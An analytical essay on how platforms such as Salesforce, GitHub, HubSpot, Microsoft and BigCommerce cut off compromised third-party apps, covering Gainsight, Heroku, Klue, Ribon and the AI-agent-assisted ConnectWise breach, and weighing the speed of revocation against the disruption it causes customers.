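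Gainsight's smaller products were probably false positives. CrowdStrike, a security firm that Gainsight hired to examine them, found no sign of an intruder in Skilljar, Staircase, Customer Communities, PX or Northpass. They ran on separate cloud accounts, and the only link CrowdStrike found to the main product was a read-only job that collected data from Skilljar, according to Gainsight's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2025). CrowdStrike reached these conclusions on 4 December, but PX customers waited another 23 days to reconnect, longer than the main product's entire outage.

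This delay is hard to justify on security grounds. It seems to have happened partly because Gainsight was moving its products to new packages, each of which needed Salesforce's approval. The new design was safer, but a product that CrowdStrike had cleared could have run on its old connection while Salesforce reviewed the new one. Salesforce did let Staircase customers keep using the old connector for a time.

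### A second interruption in January

Customers who reconnected in December began losing the connection again in January. Salesforce was ending each authorisation after 30 days, even if the app was in constant use. Gainsight hadn't expected this, because its connector replaced refresh tokens automatically.

Administrators couldn't avoid the interruption by renewing early, because Salesforce accepted a new authorisation only after the old one had expired. On Gainsight's forum, a customer called romihache described "a forced service outage every 30 days that we are powerless to prevent". The Gainsight administrators at romihache's company also needed help from other staff to complete the security steps.

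Another customer, DannyPancratz, had reconnected two products and thought he was finished. Gainsight had announced the 30-day problem by editing an old forum post, so subscribers weren't notified. He pointed out that customers in this position would see failures, open a support ticket and spend time investigating a fault that Gainsight already knew about. He also reported that his forum product wasn't writing data to Salesforce during the gaps, and asked whether Gainsight would recover it.

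Salesforce removed the 30-day limit on 26 January after "extensive technical and executive-level discussions" (Krempges, 2025, *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*). A small vendor might have found it harder to meet Salesforce's executives.

### What it cost

Neither Gainsight nor its customers appear to have published a figure for lost revenue or staff time. As a rough estimate, if 1,000 customers each needed two administrators for half a day to reconnect and check their data, the work would total 1,000 working days, or more than four years for one person. The work would have been shorter for the customers that don't use Salesforce and longer for those with several Gainsight products. This estimate leaves out the weeks of manual work before reconnection, which probably took more time.

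Lost renewals would be the most serious cost, but they are hard to trace. If an account manager missed a warning in late November and the customer left in March, nobody could be sure the outage was the cause. The timing was also bad because many companies try to close renewals before the end of the calendar year.

Most of the missing data seems to have been recoverable. Gainsight told PX customers that it could replay missed events, and DannyPancratz wrote that the recovery after the first outage had worked for his forum. Data from Gong, which records and analyses sales calls, was harder to recover because Gainsight's connection normally fetched only the previous four hours of calls. Gainsight was considering a way to recover the rest. When it restored the connection, it limited syncing to twice a day while the system worked through the backlog.

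Gainsight's business relationship with Salesforce survived the outage. Forrester's *Retention-As-A-Service Is An Intriguing Idea* describes a strategic partnership with Salesforce that Gainsight later announced. Drift, by contrast, never got its connection back.

### HubSpot and the other platforms follow

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, pulled Gainsight's app from its marketplace on 20 November, less than a day after Salesforce acted. Gainsight told customers that nobody had seen suspicious activity related to HubSpot and that the removal was only a precaution. HubSpot also disabled the app's existing connections.

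Zendesk revoked Gainsight's access the same day, and Gong had done the same by 22 November. Google disabled some of the app registrations that Gainsight used for signing in with Google accounts. This affected a small number of customers, and Gainsight advised them to switch to another sign-in method. Setting that up could require a call between Gainsight's support staff and the customer's IT and Gainsight administrators.

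HubSpot had a good argument for acting without evidence of misuse. On 20 November nobody knew how the Salesforce tokens had leaked, and a thief who had broken into Gainsight's token store might have taken HubSpot's tokens too. In the earlier Drift breach, Salesloft had wrongly said that only the Salesforce connection was affected. Even if HubSpot saw no suspicious activity, that was weak evidence of safety. The intruder tested about 250 Gainsight tokens on Salesforce four weeks before Salesforce cut off the app, and HubSpot could easily have missed a few quiet tests on its own platform.

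On the other hand, every token known to be stolen was for Salesforce. HubSpot could have searched its logs for Gainsight tokens used from unfamiliar addresses, which is how Salesforce had spotted the problem. It could also have revoked the existing tokens and let customers reconnect, which would have disabled any copies already stolen. Blocking the app added to the disruption when customers were already looking for other ways to get data into Gainsight. A company that kept its sales records in HubSpot may have lost its main source of data for Gainsight because of an attack on a platform it didn't use.

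Platforms that copy one another also risk spreading a mistake. Four companies followed Salesforce within about a week, and if Salesforce had been wrong, they would all have repeated its error. As far as is publicly known, only Salesforce had found a problem, though the number of platforms acting could give the impression that each had found one. Krempges told customers that HubSpot, Zendesk and Gong had paused their connections independently, but they were all responding to the same incident.

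A pause of several days seems justified, because HubSpot knew little and a thief could have copied its customers' data in minutes, but four weeks is much harder to defend. Gainsight told customers that HubSpot, Zendesk and Gong would each decide after their own security reviews. On 5 December it said it expected them to return only after Salesforce did. HubSpot restored the connection eight days after Salesforce and 13 days after Mandiant finished. When CyberScoop wrote about the case in late November, Gainsight had not reported any confirmed misuse in HubSpot, Zendesk or Gong, and none of its later notices mention any.

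Google at least gave Gainsight clear conditions. According to Krempges, it asked Gainsight to revoke its tokens, replace the secrets that identified its apps and complete a CASA Tier 3 assessment, a security review of the application. Gainsight could do the first two quickly, but still listed the assessment as future work after Salesforce had restored its access. A platform that wants to keep a precautionary cutoff short could ask for the quick repairs before restoring access and set a later deadline for the assessment.

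## Who acts first: GitHub and Heroku in 2022, Klue and BigCommerce in 2026

Salesforce cut off Gainsight within hours of telling it about the suspicious requests, but platforms don't always act first. In April 2022 GitHub found that someone was copying its customers' code with stolen tokens, and it asked the two vendors concerned to revoke them. One vendor, Heroku, took three days to do so, and its customers then went 39 days without part of the service.

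In June 2026 Klue, which makes software for sales teams, shut down its own connections the morning Salesforce warned it of a problem. Salesforce announced a block five days later. In September 2026 BigCommerce, a platform for online shops, removed a vendor's apps itself on the day it confirmed that someone had compromised the apps' credentials.

### GitHub leaves the revocation to the vendors

GitHub stores code for companies and individual developers. Heroku, which Salesforce owns, runs web applications for its customers. Many of those customers had Heroku fetch new code directly from GitHub. Travis CI automatically tests code when developers change it. Heroku and Travis CI both held OAuth tokens for their customers' GitHub accounts.

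On 7 April 2022 an intruder got into a Heroku database and downloaded customers' GitHub tokens, according to Heroku's (2022) incident log. The next day the intruder began using the tokens to list customers' code repositories, and on 9 April downloaded some of Heroku's own code.

GitHub noticed the intrusion on 12 April because the intruder had attacked one of its own services, npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The intruder had entered npm's systems with a stolen Amazon cloud key. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) explains that the intruder had probably found the key in private npm code downloaded with a token stolen from Heroku or Travis CI. By the evening of 13 April, GitHub knew that the theft extended well beyond npm.

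That evening GitHub revoked the tokens that it and npm used with the two vendors' apps, but no one else's. On 13 and 14 April it told Heroku and Travis CI what it had found and asked them to revoke all their users' tokens and start notifying those users. On 15 April it warned the public that the attacks "may be ongoing".

Heroku also protected itself first. Within three hours of GitHub's message, it disabled the GitHub account and token that the intruder had used to reach Heroku's code, according to Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* (2022). At 04:04 UTC on 16 April, it announced that it would revoke all its customers' GitHub tokens and create no new ones. It finished revoking them about 20 hours later.

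The stolen tokens could therefore have worked for three days after GitHub learned of the theft. It is unclear whether the intruder used them during that time. Heroku saw no intruder in its own systems after 14 April, but an intruder with a copied token can access GitHub directly. Heroku couldn't see GitHub's logs, so it asked customers to request their logs from GitHub and send it anything suspicious.

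GitHub could see much more, and found that the intruder had listed the organisations of most people who had connected the affected apps, chosen some of them as targets, and copied private repositories from dozens of organisations. It has not said what date the intruder last copied a repository.

GitHub didn't explain in its notice why it left the vendors to revoke the tokens. It had issued them, so it could presumably have cancelled them all. It may have worried about stopping other companies' software releases without warning, since it knew what its own teams would lose but not how Heroku's customers would be affected.

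I think GitHub should have revoked the tokens on 13 April. Heroku warned that the tokens might let the intruder change customers' code as well as read it, and a company could then have released the altered code to its own users. Revoking them three days earlier would have lengthened the outage from 39 days to 42. That seems a minor harm compared with that risk, especially as applications already running on Heroku were never at risk of stopping. GitHub evidently considered the danger urgent enough to revoke its own tokens on the evening of 13 April.

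### Thirty-nine days without GitHub deployment

After the revocation, Heroku's customers could no longer release code from GitHub, either through Heroku's dashboard or automatically. They also couldn't start new test runs or create review apps, which are temporary copies of an application for checking a proposed change. They could still send code to Heroku from their own computers, and Heroku pointed them to instructions for this when it announced the revocation. A week later it advised them to switch to another method instead of waiting.

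Heroku restored the connection on 25 May, and customers had to reconnect and create new tokens. The wait looks more reasonable given what investigators found during it. In early May Heroku disclosed that the intruder had also copied customers' scrambled passwords, and it reset the passwords. On 16 May it discovered that on 7 April the intruder had downloaded a second database, which contained settings for customers' test and review apps. If Heroku had reopened the connection after a week, it would have been collecting new tokens without knowing how much of its system the intruder had reached.

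Heroku also used the time to review how much access it requested. Heroku's *Plans to Re-enable the GitHub Integration* (2022) says its tokens carried GitHub's "repo" permission, which covers private code. In its incident review, Heroku said it wanted to explore a safer kind of token with GitHub. Heroku would have to prove that it held a matching private key each time it used one, so a thief would need to steal both the token and the key.

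Heroku itself may have been the victim of a similar theft. It traced the intruder's first credential to an old private GitHub repository of its own. It believed the intruder had reached that repository through another company's integration but couldn't find out which one.

### Klue shuts itself off

Klue's Battlecards app, which gives salespeople short guides to competing against rival products, exchanges data with Salesforce. On 11 June 2026 an intruder used a stolen access token for Klue's GitHub account to add code to the service that runs its integrations. The code collected customers' tokens, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). Huntress (2026), one of the affected customers, reported that the intruder got in with an old credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never cancelled.

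The thefts from Salesforce began the same day. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the earliest activity to 12:56 UTC. According to *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (McCabe and Feminella, 2026), a report for the security company ReliaQuest, the intruder's scripts copied records for almost 24 hours. In at least one tenant, the scripts sent nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes. Salesforce returns up to 2,000 records per request, so that many queries could copy almost two million records.

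On 12 June Salesforce told Klue that it suspected unauthorised activity. The same morning, Klue disabled the affected servers and the compromised GitHub tokens, and replaced its OAuth credentials. Datadog gives a slightly different order, in which Klue cut off access to Salesforce on 12 June and revoked all customers' tokens on 13 June. Both accounts could be right if Klue dealt with Salesforce first and its other connections the next day.

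Klue's response seems to have stopped the theft. CrowdStrike found no sign of the intruder in Klue's systems after 12 June. *The impact of the Klue breach on Tines and our customers* (Kinsella, 2026) reports that investigators also found no unauthorised access after that date at Tines, an affected software company.

It is less certain who noticed the intrusion first. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, credits ReliaQuest with detecting it and alerting Klue. But the article also lists ReliaQuest among the victims, while ReliaQuest says it doesn't use Klue and was unaffected. The CrowdStrike summary, which credits Salesforce with a warning on 12 June, seems more reliable.

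If that is right, Salesforce did roughly what GitHub had done four years earlier and told the vendor before blocking the app. This time the delay was at most a few hours, because Klue acted the same morning, but a few hours can still matter when a script can copy so many records in 15 minutes. Salesforce could have suspended the app's access while it contacted Klue. Klue's customers would have lost little, since Klue was about to disconnect them anyway.

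### Nine connections at once

Klue also closed its connections to services that Salesforce did not control. Huntress lists nine services in all: Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Gong, Chorus, Clari, Google Drive and Slack. In the Drift case, by contrast, Google cut off Drift Email eight days after the first revocation at Salesforce.

Gong then blocked Klue as well. Klue had told Gong about the breach and given it four internet addresses the intruder had used. Gong searched its logs for them and found that the intruder may have seen the names, job titles and email addresses of some customers' staff. Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026) says the company revoked Klue's tokens, blocked the four addresses and refused all further requests from Klue. Customers couldn't reconnect until further notice. Gong published this on 19 June but didn't say when it had imposed the block.

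Gong's search shows why a platform needs the vendor's help even if it intends to act alone. Klue knew which addresses the intruder had used, and Gong had logs of the requests made from them. Without those addresses, Gong would have had to use its logs alone to tell the intruder's requests from Klue's normal ones.

### What Salesforce's block added

On 17 June Salesforce announced that it had disabled the Battlecards app for all customers. As far as is publicly known, the theft had ended five days earlier, and Klue had already revoked the tokens and closed the connection. Disabling the app therefore probably didn't prevent any further theft.

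The block was still useful as a precaution, because neither Salesforce nor a customer could easily check that Klue had removed all of the intruder's code. CrowdStrike didn't finish its investigation until 30 June, and until then the block stopped Klue from reopening the connection to Salesforce on its own judgement.

Salesforce's announcement also made the incident public. Klue had been sending updates to customers, and Huntress called the company forthcoming, but only people with a Klue account could read the updates on its website. Klue published its first general statement on 19 June, after several security companies had written about the breach (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*).

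Customers found out at different times. LastPass, which makes a password manager, learned of the incident on 12 June. Klue sent a general alert on 13 June without identifying the customers whose data the intruder had taken. On 16 June, some of Huntress's staff received emails in which the sender claimed to have downloaded the company's data and gave it 48 hours to respond. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, confirmed on 17 June that the intruder had reached its Salesforce account.

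Klue may not have known whom to warn. The intruder had copied the data from Salesforce and Gong, and Huntress had to obtain logs from both to work out what it had lost. Salesforce could more easily identify the victims because it had the logs for all of them. It said on 17 June that it was working directly with affected customers, but did not say when it had first contacted them. A prompt warning would have let customers prepare their staff for the extortion emails and begin checking what the intruder had copied, though it would not have recovered the data.

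Salesforce's notice expired on 17 July, but Salesforce didn't announce that it had readmitted the app. After CrowdStrike finished, Klue said it was working with customers to restore integrations, but it didn't say which ones had returned. As with Drift, Salesforce hadn't published what Klue would have to do to get the block lifted.

### BigCommerce removes the Ribon apps

BigCommerce runs online shops for other businesses. Between 13 and 17 September 2026, intruders used compromised credentials for two apps, Ribon and Ribon 1.5, to add malicious scripts to a small number of those shops. They obtained shoppers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and delivery addresses. SC Media's *BigCommerce merchants impacted by third-party app data breach* (2026) reports that BigCommerce confirmed the compromise on 17 September and removed the apps immediately.

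BigCommerce therefore acted soon after confirming the problem. Most of the delay came earlier, during the four days the scripts were running. BigCommerce hasn't said when it first suspected the apps. A temporary block would have prevented much of the theft if the company noticed something odd on 14 September and spent three days confirming it, but a policy of acting sooner would not have helped if it suspected nothing before 17 September.

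The case for acting on suspicion is stronger here than in the Klue incident, because a script on a shop's website can take data from every new visitor until someone removes it. Shoppers couldn't protect themselves, because they didn't know which apps the shop used and couldn't disconnect them. But removing an app by mistake could disrupt sales at shops that depend on it.

Removing an app doesn't necessarily delete a script that an intruder has already placed on a website. Someone has to check each shop, and BigCommerce can do this more easily than a vendor whose own credentials criminals have stolen. Master of Malt, a British online drinks shop affected by the breach, reported it to the UK's data protection regulator. Law firms have begun looking for claimants.

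| Incident | Who found the misuse | Who ended the access | First known misuse to cut-off | Delay after the platform knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroku, 2022 | GitHub | Heroku | 8 days | 3 days |
| Klue, 2026 | Probably Salesforce | Klue | About 1 day | Hours at most |
| Ribon, 2026 | Not public | BigCommerce | 4 days | None after confirmation |

The Klue row covers only its connection to Salesforce.

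### Should the vendor be the one to revoke?

The best reason to let the vendor act is that it knows which services its tokens give access to and can examine the systems that the intruder broke into. A platform can shut off only its own connection, and the intruder may already be using the vendor's tokens elsewhere. Klue closed nine connections within about a day of learning of the breach. Nine platforms acting separately would probably have taken much longer, and some might not have heard about the breach in time.

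The vendor can also tell customers how to keep working. Heroku's revocation notice linked to other ways of releasing code. GitHub would have had trouble compiling such alternatives for every app on its platform. The vendor has to manage reconnection in any case, because it must fix its systems before it can safely store new tokens.

But vendors can be slow to notice a theft. Heroku learned of its breach from GitHub six days after the intruder had taken the tokens. Klue was faster, but it too seems to have needed a warning from outside. This is partly because a thief can use a copied token without going through the vendor's systems, so the vendor's records may look normal while the platform's logs contain many strange requests.

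A vendor also has a conflict of interest, because cutting off its app disrupts its product and draws attention to the breach. It therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence or to describe the problem narrowly. These cases give only mixed support for that concern. Klue closed every connection that might have been at risk, including several from which nobody has reported a theft, and Heroku kept its own connection closed for more than five weeks.

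The conflict seems to affect what vendors tell people more than what they switch off. Klue made its first public statement a week after it found the breach, and Salesloft's early notices about Drift were misleading. A platform that leaves revocation to the vendor should therefore warn customers itself, as GitHub did. Between 15 and 27 April, GitHub notified the victims it could identify in stages, starting with those whose code the intruder had downloaded.

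The vendor may also be unable to secure its own systems. Klue's intruder could change the code that handled customers' tokens, so if Klue had issued new tokens before removing that code, the intruder could have collected those too. Klue seems to have avoided this by disabling the affected servers the same morning. Salesloft, however, invited Drift customers to reconnect before it knew how its intruder had got in.

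I think the platform should normally revoke the stolen tokens as soon as it has good evidence of misuse, and contact the vendor at the same time. The platform can see the misuse, and it doesn't need to understand the whole breach to stop the attacker from using its service. The vendor can then close its other connections, look for the attacker and prepare customers to reconnect.

A platform sometimes has a good reason to let the vendor go first, such as when customers need the app for urgent work and the vendor can shut off the thief without shutting off everyone else. The platform should then set a deadline measured in hours and revoke the tokens itself if the vendor misses it. In 2022, GitHub announced no deadline and left customers' tokens in place for three days while Heroku worked out what to do.

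## ConnectWise and Microsoft 365, October 2026

Early on October 15, 2026, an intruder with a stolen credential for ConnectWise's Microsoft 365 backup app began signing in to one customer's tenant after another. The main run took less than two and a half hours, so even a deadline of a few hours would have been too long. ConnectWise disabled the app two days later. Microsoft can also disable an app in every tenant, but no published account of the incident says that it did.

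The shutdown put customers at risk because the app itself protected them. Cloud Backup keeps copies of email, files and Teams chats so that a business can recover them after an accident or a ransomware attack. For 11 days, while an intruder might have been inside their tenants, most of its customers had no new backups and couldn't restore anything from the old ones.

### Two days before the shutdown

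Help Net Security puts the main run of sign-ins between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October. Some hours earlier, another ConnectWise app had made itself an administrator in one tenant and added new credentials there. Huntress, the security firm that spotted the sign-ins, warned the public on 16 October in a post that iTnews reproduces, and ConnectWise published its first advisory the same day. On 17 October ConnectWise disabled seven application identities belonging to the backup app and to Cloud Management, a product for managing users and licences.

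Sources disagree on when ConnectWise noticed the problem. Its status page gives 14 October, according to The Hacker News' *ConnectWise Suspends Cloud Backup After Attackers Compromise Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026). Help Net Security gives 15 October and ITPro gives 16 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* reports that the company began investigating suspicious activity on 15 October and had traced it to the application identities by 17 October. Time zones may explain part of the disagreement, since the main run began late on the evening of 14 October, US Pacific time.

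How well ConnectWise responded depends largely on what it knew on 14 October. If it knew then that someone had its credential, it could have prevented the main run by shutting the app down that night. If it had seen only some odd activity, and did not connect it with the backup app until 16 October, it acted within about a day of understanding the problem. The public accounts don't show which happened.

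The hour of the shutdown is also uncertain. ITPro reports that ConnectWise shut off access to Cloud Backup at 05:00 UTC on 17 October, but The Hacker News, citing ConnectWise, says the company disabled the seven identities at 07:00. Both could be right if ConnectWise closed the service two hours before it disabled the identities. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* adds that ConnectWise saw no successful attacks after 05:00 in the environments it monitors, which fits the service closing at that time. Either way, the credential kept working for almost two days after the main run began.

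It is hard to tell how much harm those two days did. The last malicious sign-in that The Hacker News reports from the intruder's original address was at 08:45 UTC on 15 October. But the intruder had other addresses, and ConnectWise was still finding new ones on 18 October. David Raissipour, ConnectWise's chief technology officer, said that someone kept trying after the company revoked its credentials, and every attempt failed (Haranas (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack*). The shutdown therefore seems to have blocked real attempts.

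### How fast were the AI agents?

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents carry out a break-in, from the first scan to copying data, with little human help. ARTEX is intended for testing an organisation's defences. Microsoft found that it sped up scanning targets, guessing passwords and misusing apps that customers had already approved.

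News reports widely repeated that the attack made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft as applying this figure to the attempts on ConnectWise's customers. But Microsoft also used it to describe a separate campaign to guess passwords at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October, which peaked on 11 October at 2,900 failures a minute. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that none of those guesses worked. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes both uses of the figure from Microsoft's post.

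The figure of 2,900 attempts a minute probably applies only to the password guessing. At that rate, the intruder could have tried every targeted tenant once in less than a minute. The observed sign-ins with ConnectWise's credentials were much slower. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes a burst of more than 200 in under four minutes, or a little over 50 a minute. Huntress saw them arrive a few seconds apart. This fits an even spread over the main run, since attempts on 2,250 tenants would then have come about four seconds apart.

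Even at the slower rate, customers had no realistic chance to react. Progressive Computing, a New York State IT firm that manages its clients' systems, learned of the problem on 16 October and treated it as an emergency from the start. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) reports that the firm still needed several hours to establish that neither it nor its clients were affected. That is longer than the main run took, and the firm had a warning that didn't exist on the morning of the 15th.

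Microsoft also found that in Storm-0940's wider campaign, which included the ConnectWise attack, the group sometimes gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. With ConnectWise's credentials, the intruder could skip the slowest part of a break-in because the apps already had broad permissions. Huntress described later activity in two tenants. The same scripted takeover happened in both, and in one it took about five minutes.

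### How many tenants did the intruder reach?

Huntress and Microsoft counted different things, and neither has published a total for compromised customers.

| Counted by | What it counted | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Huntress, 16 October | Confirmed unauthorised sign-ins | 162 |
| Huntress, later | Sign-in activity from the intruder's infrastructure | More than 1,000 |
| Huntress, later | Sign-ins that appeared to succeed | More than 300 |
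| Microsoft, 21 October | Attempted sign-ins with ConnectWise credentials | More than 2,250 |

Jonathan Semon, an analyst at Huntress, cautioned that the app wasn't present in some of the 300 tenants, so a recorded success didn't always give the intruder access (Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*). Cybernews went further than Huntress, describing all 300 as organisations that hackers had broken into. Microsoft also warned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone read or copied data, although it found later activity, such as changed credentials and administrator roles, in multiple tenants.

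Huntress had reviewed sign-in logs from more than 10,000 tenants with ConnectWise apps, and about 3% of those tenants showed an apparently successful sign-in. The shutdown must therefore have interrupted backups for many more customers than the intruder reached. The same credential would have worked in the other tenants that had approved the app, so the low share doesn't make the shutdown excessive. But most of the customers whose backups were interrupted would have seen no sign of trouble in their own logs.

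### What Microsoft did before ConnectWise acted

No published account reports that Microsoft disabled the app, rejected its credential or restricted its access before 17 October. Raissipour said that Microsoft was in constant contact and provided "threat information and help as needed", and that the incident had "nothing to do with Microsoft". Microsoft said the attack didn't involve a flaw in its systems or a breach of them. Microsoft may have privately pressed ConnectWise to shut the app down, but nobody has reported that it did.

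Microsoft's logs probably held enough information for it to act on 15 October. The sign-ins as ConnectWise's apps came from the same range of internet addresses as the password guessing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). By then that range had produced more than 151,000 failed logons in four days. The backup app normally connected from inside Microsoft's own cloud, so sign-ins from a commercial hosting company should have looked strange even without the guessing. Microsoft hasn't said when it linked the sign-ins to the guessing, and the connection may have been much less obvious at the time than in the published report.

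Other signals would have been less reliable. Microsoft Defender has an alert for an app that makes itself a global administrator, as happened in the tenants Huntress examined. But Huntress also saw ConnectWise apps give themselves administrator roles, mostly for managing email, in about 50 other organisations, and thought this was probably ConnectWise's normal automation. If a platform disabled an app for every customer whenever the app gave itself an administrator role, it might soon disable one that was working as designed.

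Microsoft could in principle have responded more narrowly, by refusing ConnectWise's credentials from the unfamiliar address range and still accepting them from the app's usual location, so that backups continued. The intruder could have moved to new addresses, but the block would at least have delayed the intruder. Customers couldn't easily set such a rule themselves. Eurasia Review points out that Microsoft's address and risk rules for software identities don't cover apps that an outside vendor offers to many tenants. Multifactor authentication didn't help either, because the app signed in without a person who could be asked for a second factor.

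Microsoft would have had to block the app quickly to protect most tenants. If the intruder worked through the list at an even pace, a block half an hour after the first sign-in of the main run would have spared almost four-fifths of the tenants, while a block after two hours would have spared only about one in seven. Access tokens that Entra had already issued could have worked for about another hour after the block. The run began after 11 p.m. at Microsoft's headquarters and after 2 a.m. on the US east coast. If the procedure had required waking a senior manager, contacting ConnectWise and agreeing on a plan, the intruder would probably have finished first.

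Raissipour took a similar view of people reading logs, saying that signs of an attack that monitoring tools used to collect over hours now appear in "microbursts of seconds" (Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*). He has an interest in saying so because his company missed or was slow to stop this attack and is building a product to detect such attacks. But the times Huntress recorded support his claim. For a case like this, Microsoft would need software that can impose a temporary block automatically, with a person reviewing it soon afterwards.

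A short block would have done little harm to most customers. A backup app can usually catch up after missing an hour or even one night, though a customer in the middle of restoring files would be affected at once. The harm rises steeply after that, because each further day without backups leaves more work unprotected. This is a reason to block such an app early and then work hard to shorten the block. Microsoft's switch seems poorly suited to this, because it marks the vendor as having violated the services agreement.

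### Losing backups during a break-in

More than 2,300 of the IT firms that use ConnectWise lost Cloud Backup. Their scheduled backups stopped, and they could not open the archives or restore anything from them. ConnectWise said the archives were intact and encrypted, and that it had no evidence the intruder had reached them.

Customers had particular reason to want those archives in the days after 15 October. The stolen credential let its holder change email and files as well as read them, so an intruder could have deleted a client's documents or damaged them and demanded payment. The client would then have needed a backup that its provider couldn't open. Such damage was less likely because Storm-0940 mainly aims to steal data, but Microsoft didn't publicly identify the group until four days after the shutdown.

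The shutdown also left a gap in the backups. Eurasia Review reports that ConnectWise acknowledged there were no snapshots between the last successful one before the shutdown and the first one after it. If an employee wrote a contract on 19 October and deleted it by mistake on 25 October, Cloud Backup would never have held a copy. Neither reconnecting nor waiting could fill the gap, whereas Gainsight's customers could recover most of the data they missed.

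ConnectWise also took SaaS Security offline, about eight hours after it cut off Cloud Backup. SaaS Security monitors customers' cloud services and alerts them to problems, so some IT firms lost part of their monitoring just as they had to search for an intruder. ConnectWise called the suspension a precaution. SaaS Security signed in to Microsoft 365 using methods similar to Cloud Backup's, which was a fair reason to suspect it on 17 October, but nobody has reported any misuse of it, and as far as anyone has shown, the suspicion was mistaken.

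ConnectWise gave the same explanation for suspending Cloud Management. Raissipour said on 19 October that his company had seen no activity there. But according to Huntress, the app that planted credentials in the hours before the main run belonged to Cloud Management, and Microsoft later found that the intruder controlled several ConnectWise apps. Disabling only the product in which ConnectWise itself had seen misuse might have left the intruder another way in.

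ConnectWise may have been able to cut off the intruder and keep the archives available. The stolen credential opened customers' live Microsoft 365 data, and the archives were in separate storage. A block by Microsoft would have closed only the connection to Microsoft 365, so customers might still have been able to open their archives and copy out urgent files. ConnectWise closed both the connection and the archives. It didn't yet know how the intruder had obtained the credential, and Raissipour said it would be "catastrophic" to bring the service back without knowing that the environment was safe. That was a good reason for caution in the first few days, but it would be a weaker reason for refusing an emergency copy to a customer that had lost its files.

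### What the shutdown left in place

The credentials the intruder planted on other apps remained after the shutdown. Huntress found and removed the one on its own app. Other customers had to search for theirs, and IT firms had to do this in every tenant they managed, including those with an old, unused connection under Cloud Backup's former name, SkyKick.

ConnectWise helped from outside by publishing instructions with screenshots and running training sessions every two hours, day and night. Burke reports that the company also planned to release scripts to speed up the search. Keith Nelson, who runs an IT firm in California, said the scripts would make a big difference to smaller firms, which can't afford a full-time employee to watch the logs.

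Some firms will have missed something. Dustin Bolander, who runs an IT firm and an insurance business for the industry, believes the group is still inside tenants whose owners haven't noticed. He can't know this, and an insurer may be inclined to expect the worst. But the search was hard because Microsoft doesn't record some kinds of data access by apps, so even a careful customer might not be able to tell what the intruder had read.

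A faster shutdown would have reduced this work more than any script, because nobody needs to find and remove hidden credentials in tenants the intruder never reached. But even a block within half an hour might have come too late for tenants reached early in the run.

### Eleven days to restoration

To restore Cloud Backup, ConnectWise had to replace the certificates used by the product's more than 4,000 separate services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. On 19 October the company couldn't give a date for the product's return. Two days later Raissipour hoped to finish by the end of that week. On 25 October ConnectWise was still testing, and it planned to let the first IT firms back in the next day if the tests went well.

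ConnectWise gave priority to firms that needed archived data to restore files for their clients. After these firms had reconnected and confirmed that backups and restores worked, ConnectWise opened the service to everyone on 28 October. It held back the automatic warnings about missed backups until customers had time to reconnect, because they would otherwise have received hundreds of thousands of warnings.

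The last obstacle to the app's return was Microsoft's check of ConnectWise's identity. The old app was registered to SkyKick, which ConnectWise had bought in 2024, and the new one was to carry ConnectWise's name. Raissipour said that Microsoft wanted to be sure ConnectWise wasn't "a scammer pretending to be SkyKick", and that this took "a couple of extra days". No source reports that Microsoft took any part in switching the app off.

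The check was reasonable, because thousands of administrators were expecting a request to approve a new backup app with very broad permissions, which would have been a good opportunity for a fraudster. But two days is a long time for customers who have already gone more than a week without backups. Microsoft was in contact with ConnectWise throughout and could perhaps have verified the new registration while ConnectWise was still testing. The date ConnectWise asked for verification isn't public.

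The outage lasted beyond 28 October for many customers because someone had to approve the new app in each tenant before backups could resume there. Some IT firms had connected SkyKick so long ago that ConnectWise expected them to have forgotten how to connect it. A firm that hadn't searched for planted credentials could have restarted its client's backups while the intruder still had access.

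## Apps that were blocked by mistake or on suspicion

Every shutdown described so far followed a real theft of credentials, though some of the disabled products, such as Salesloft's sales product, turned out not to have been compromised.

In two older cases, nobody had broken into the vendor. In August 2020 Apple stopped one developer's Mac apps from opening because an automated system had wrongly flagged him. In October 2009 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, disabled a harmless Microsoft add-on along with a plug-in that had a real flaw. This software ran on people's own computers rather than in a tenant, but Apple and Mozilla could disable it on every connected computer, much as Salesforce can disable an app for every customer.

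ConnectWise also disabled eight extensions to its remote-access tool in November 2026. It had good evidence against one of them and published none against three others.

### Apple stops Charlie Monroe's apps

Charlie Monroe writes Mac apps, including Eon for tracking working time and UctoX for sending invoices. Developers who distribute Mac apps outside Apple's App Store sign them with a certificate from Apple, which lets a Mac confirm where the apps came from. If Apple revokes the certificate, no Mac connected to the internet will run anything signed with it, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020).

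Apple revoked Monroe's certificate on 4 August 2020. He woke to an inbox full of complaints that his apps wouldn't open, and found that Apple no longer seemed to recognise him as a member of its developer programme. He told AppleInsider that Apple had given him no warning or reason. He tried every contact channel Apple offers developers, including the telephone line, and none worked.

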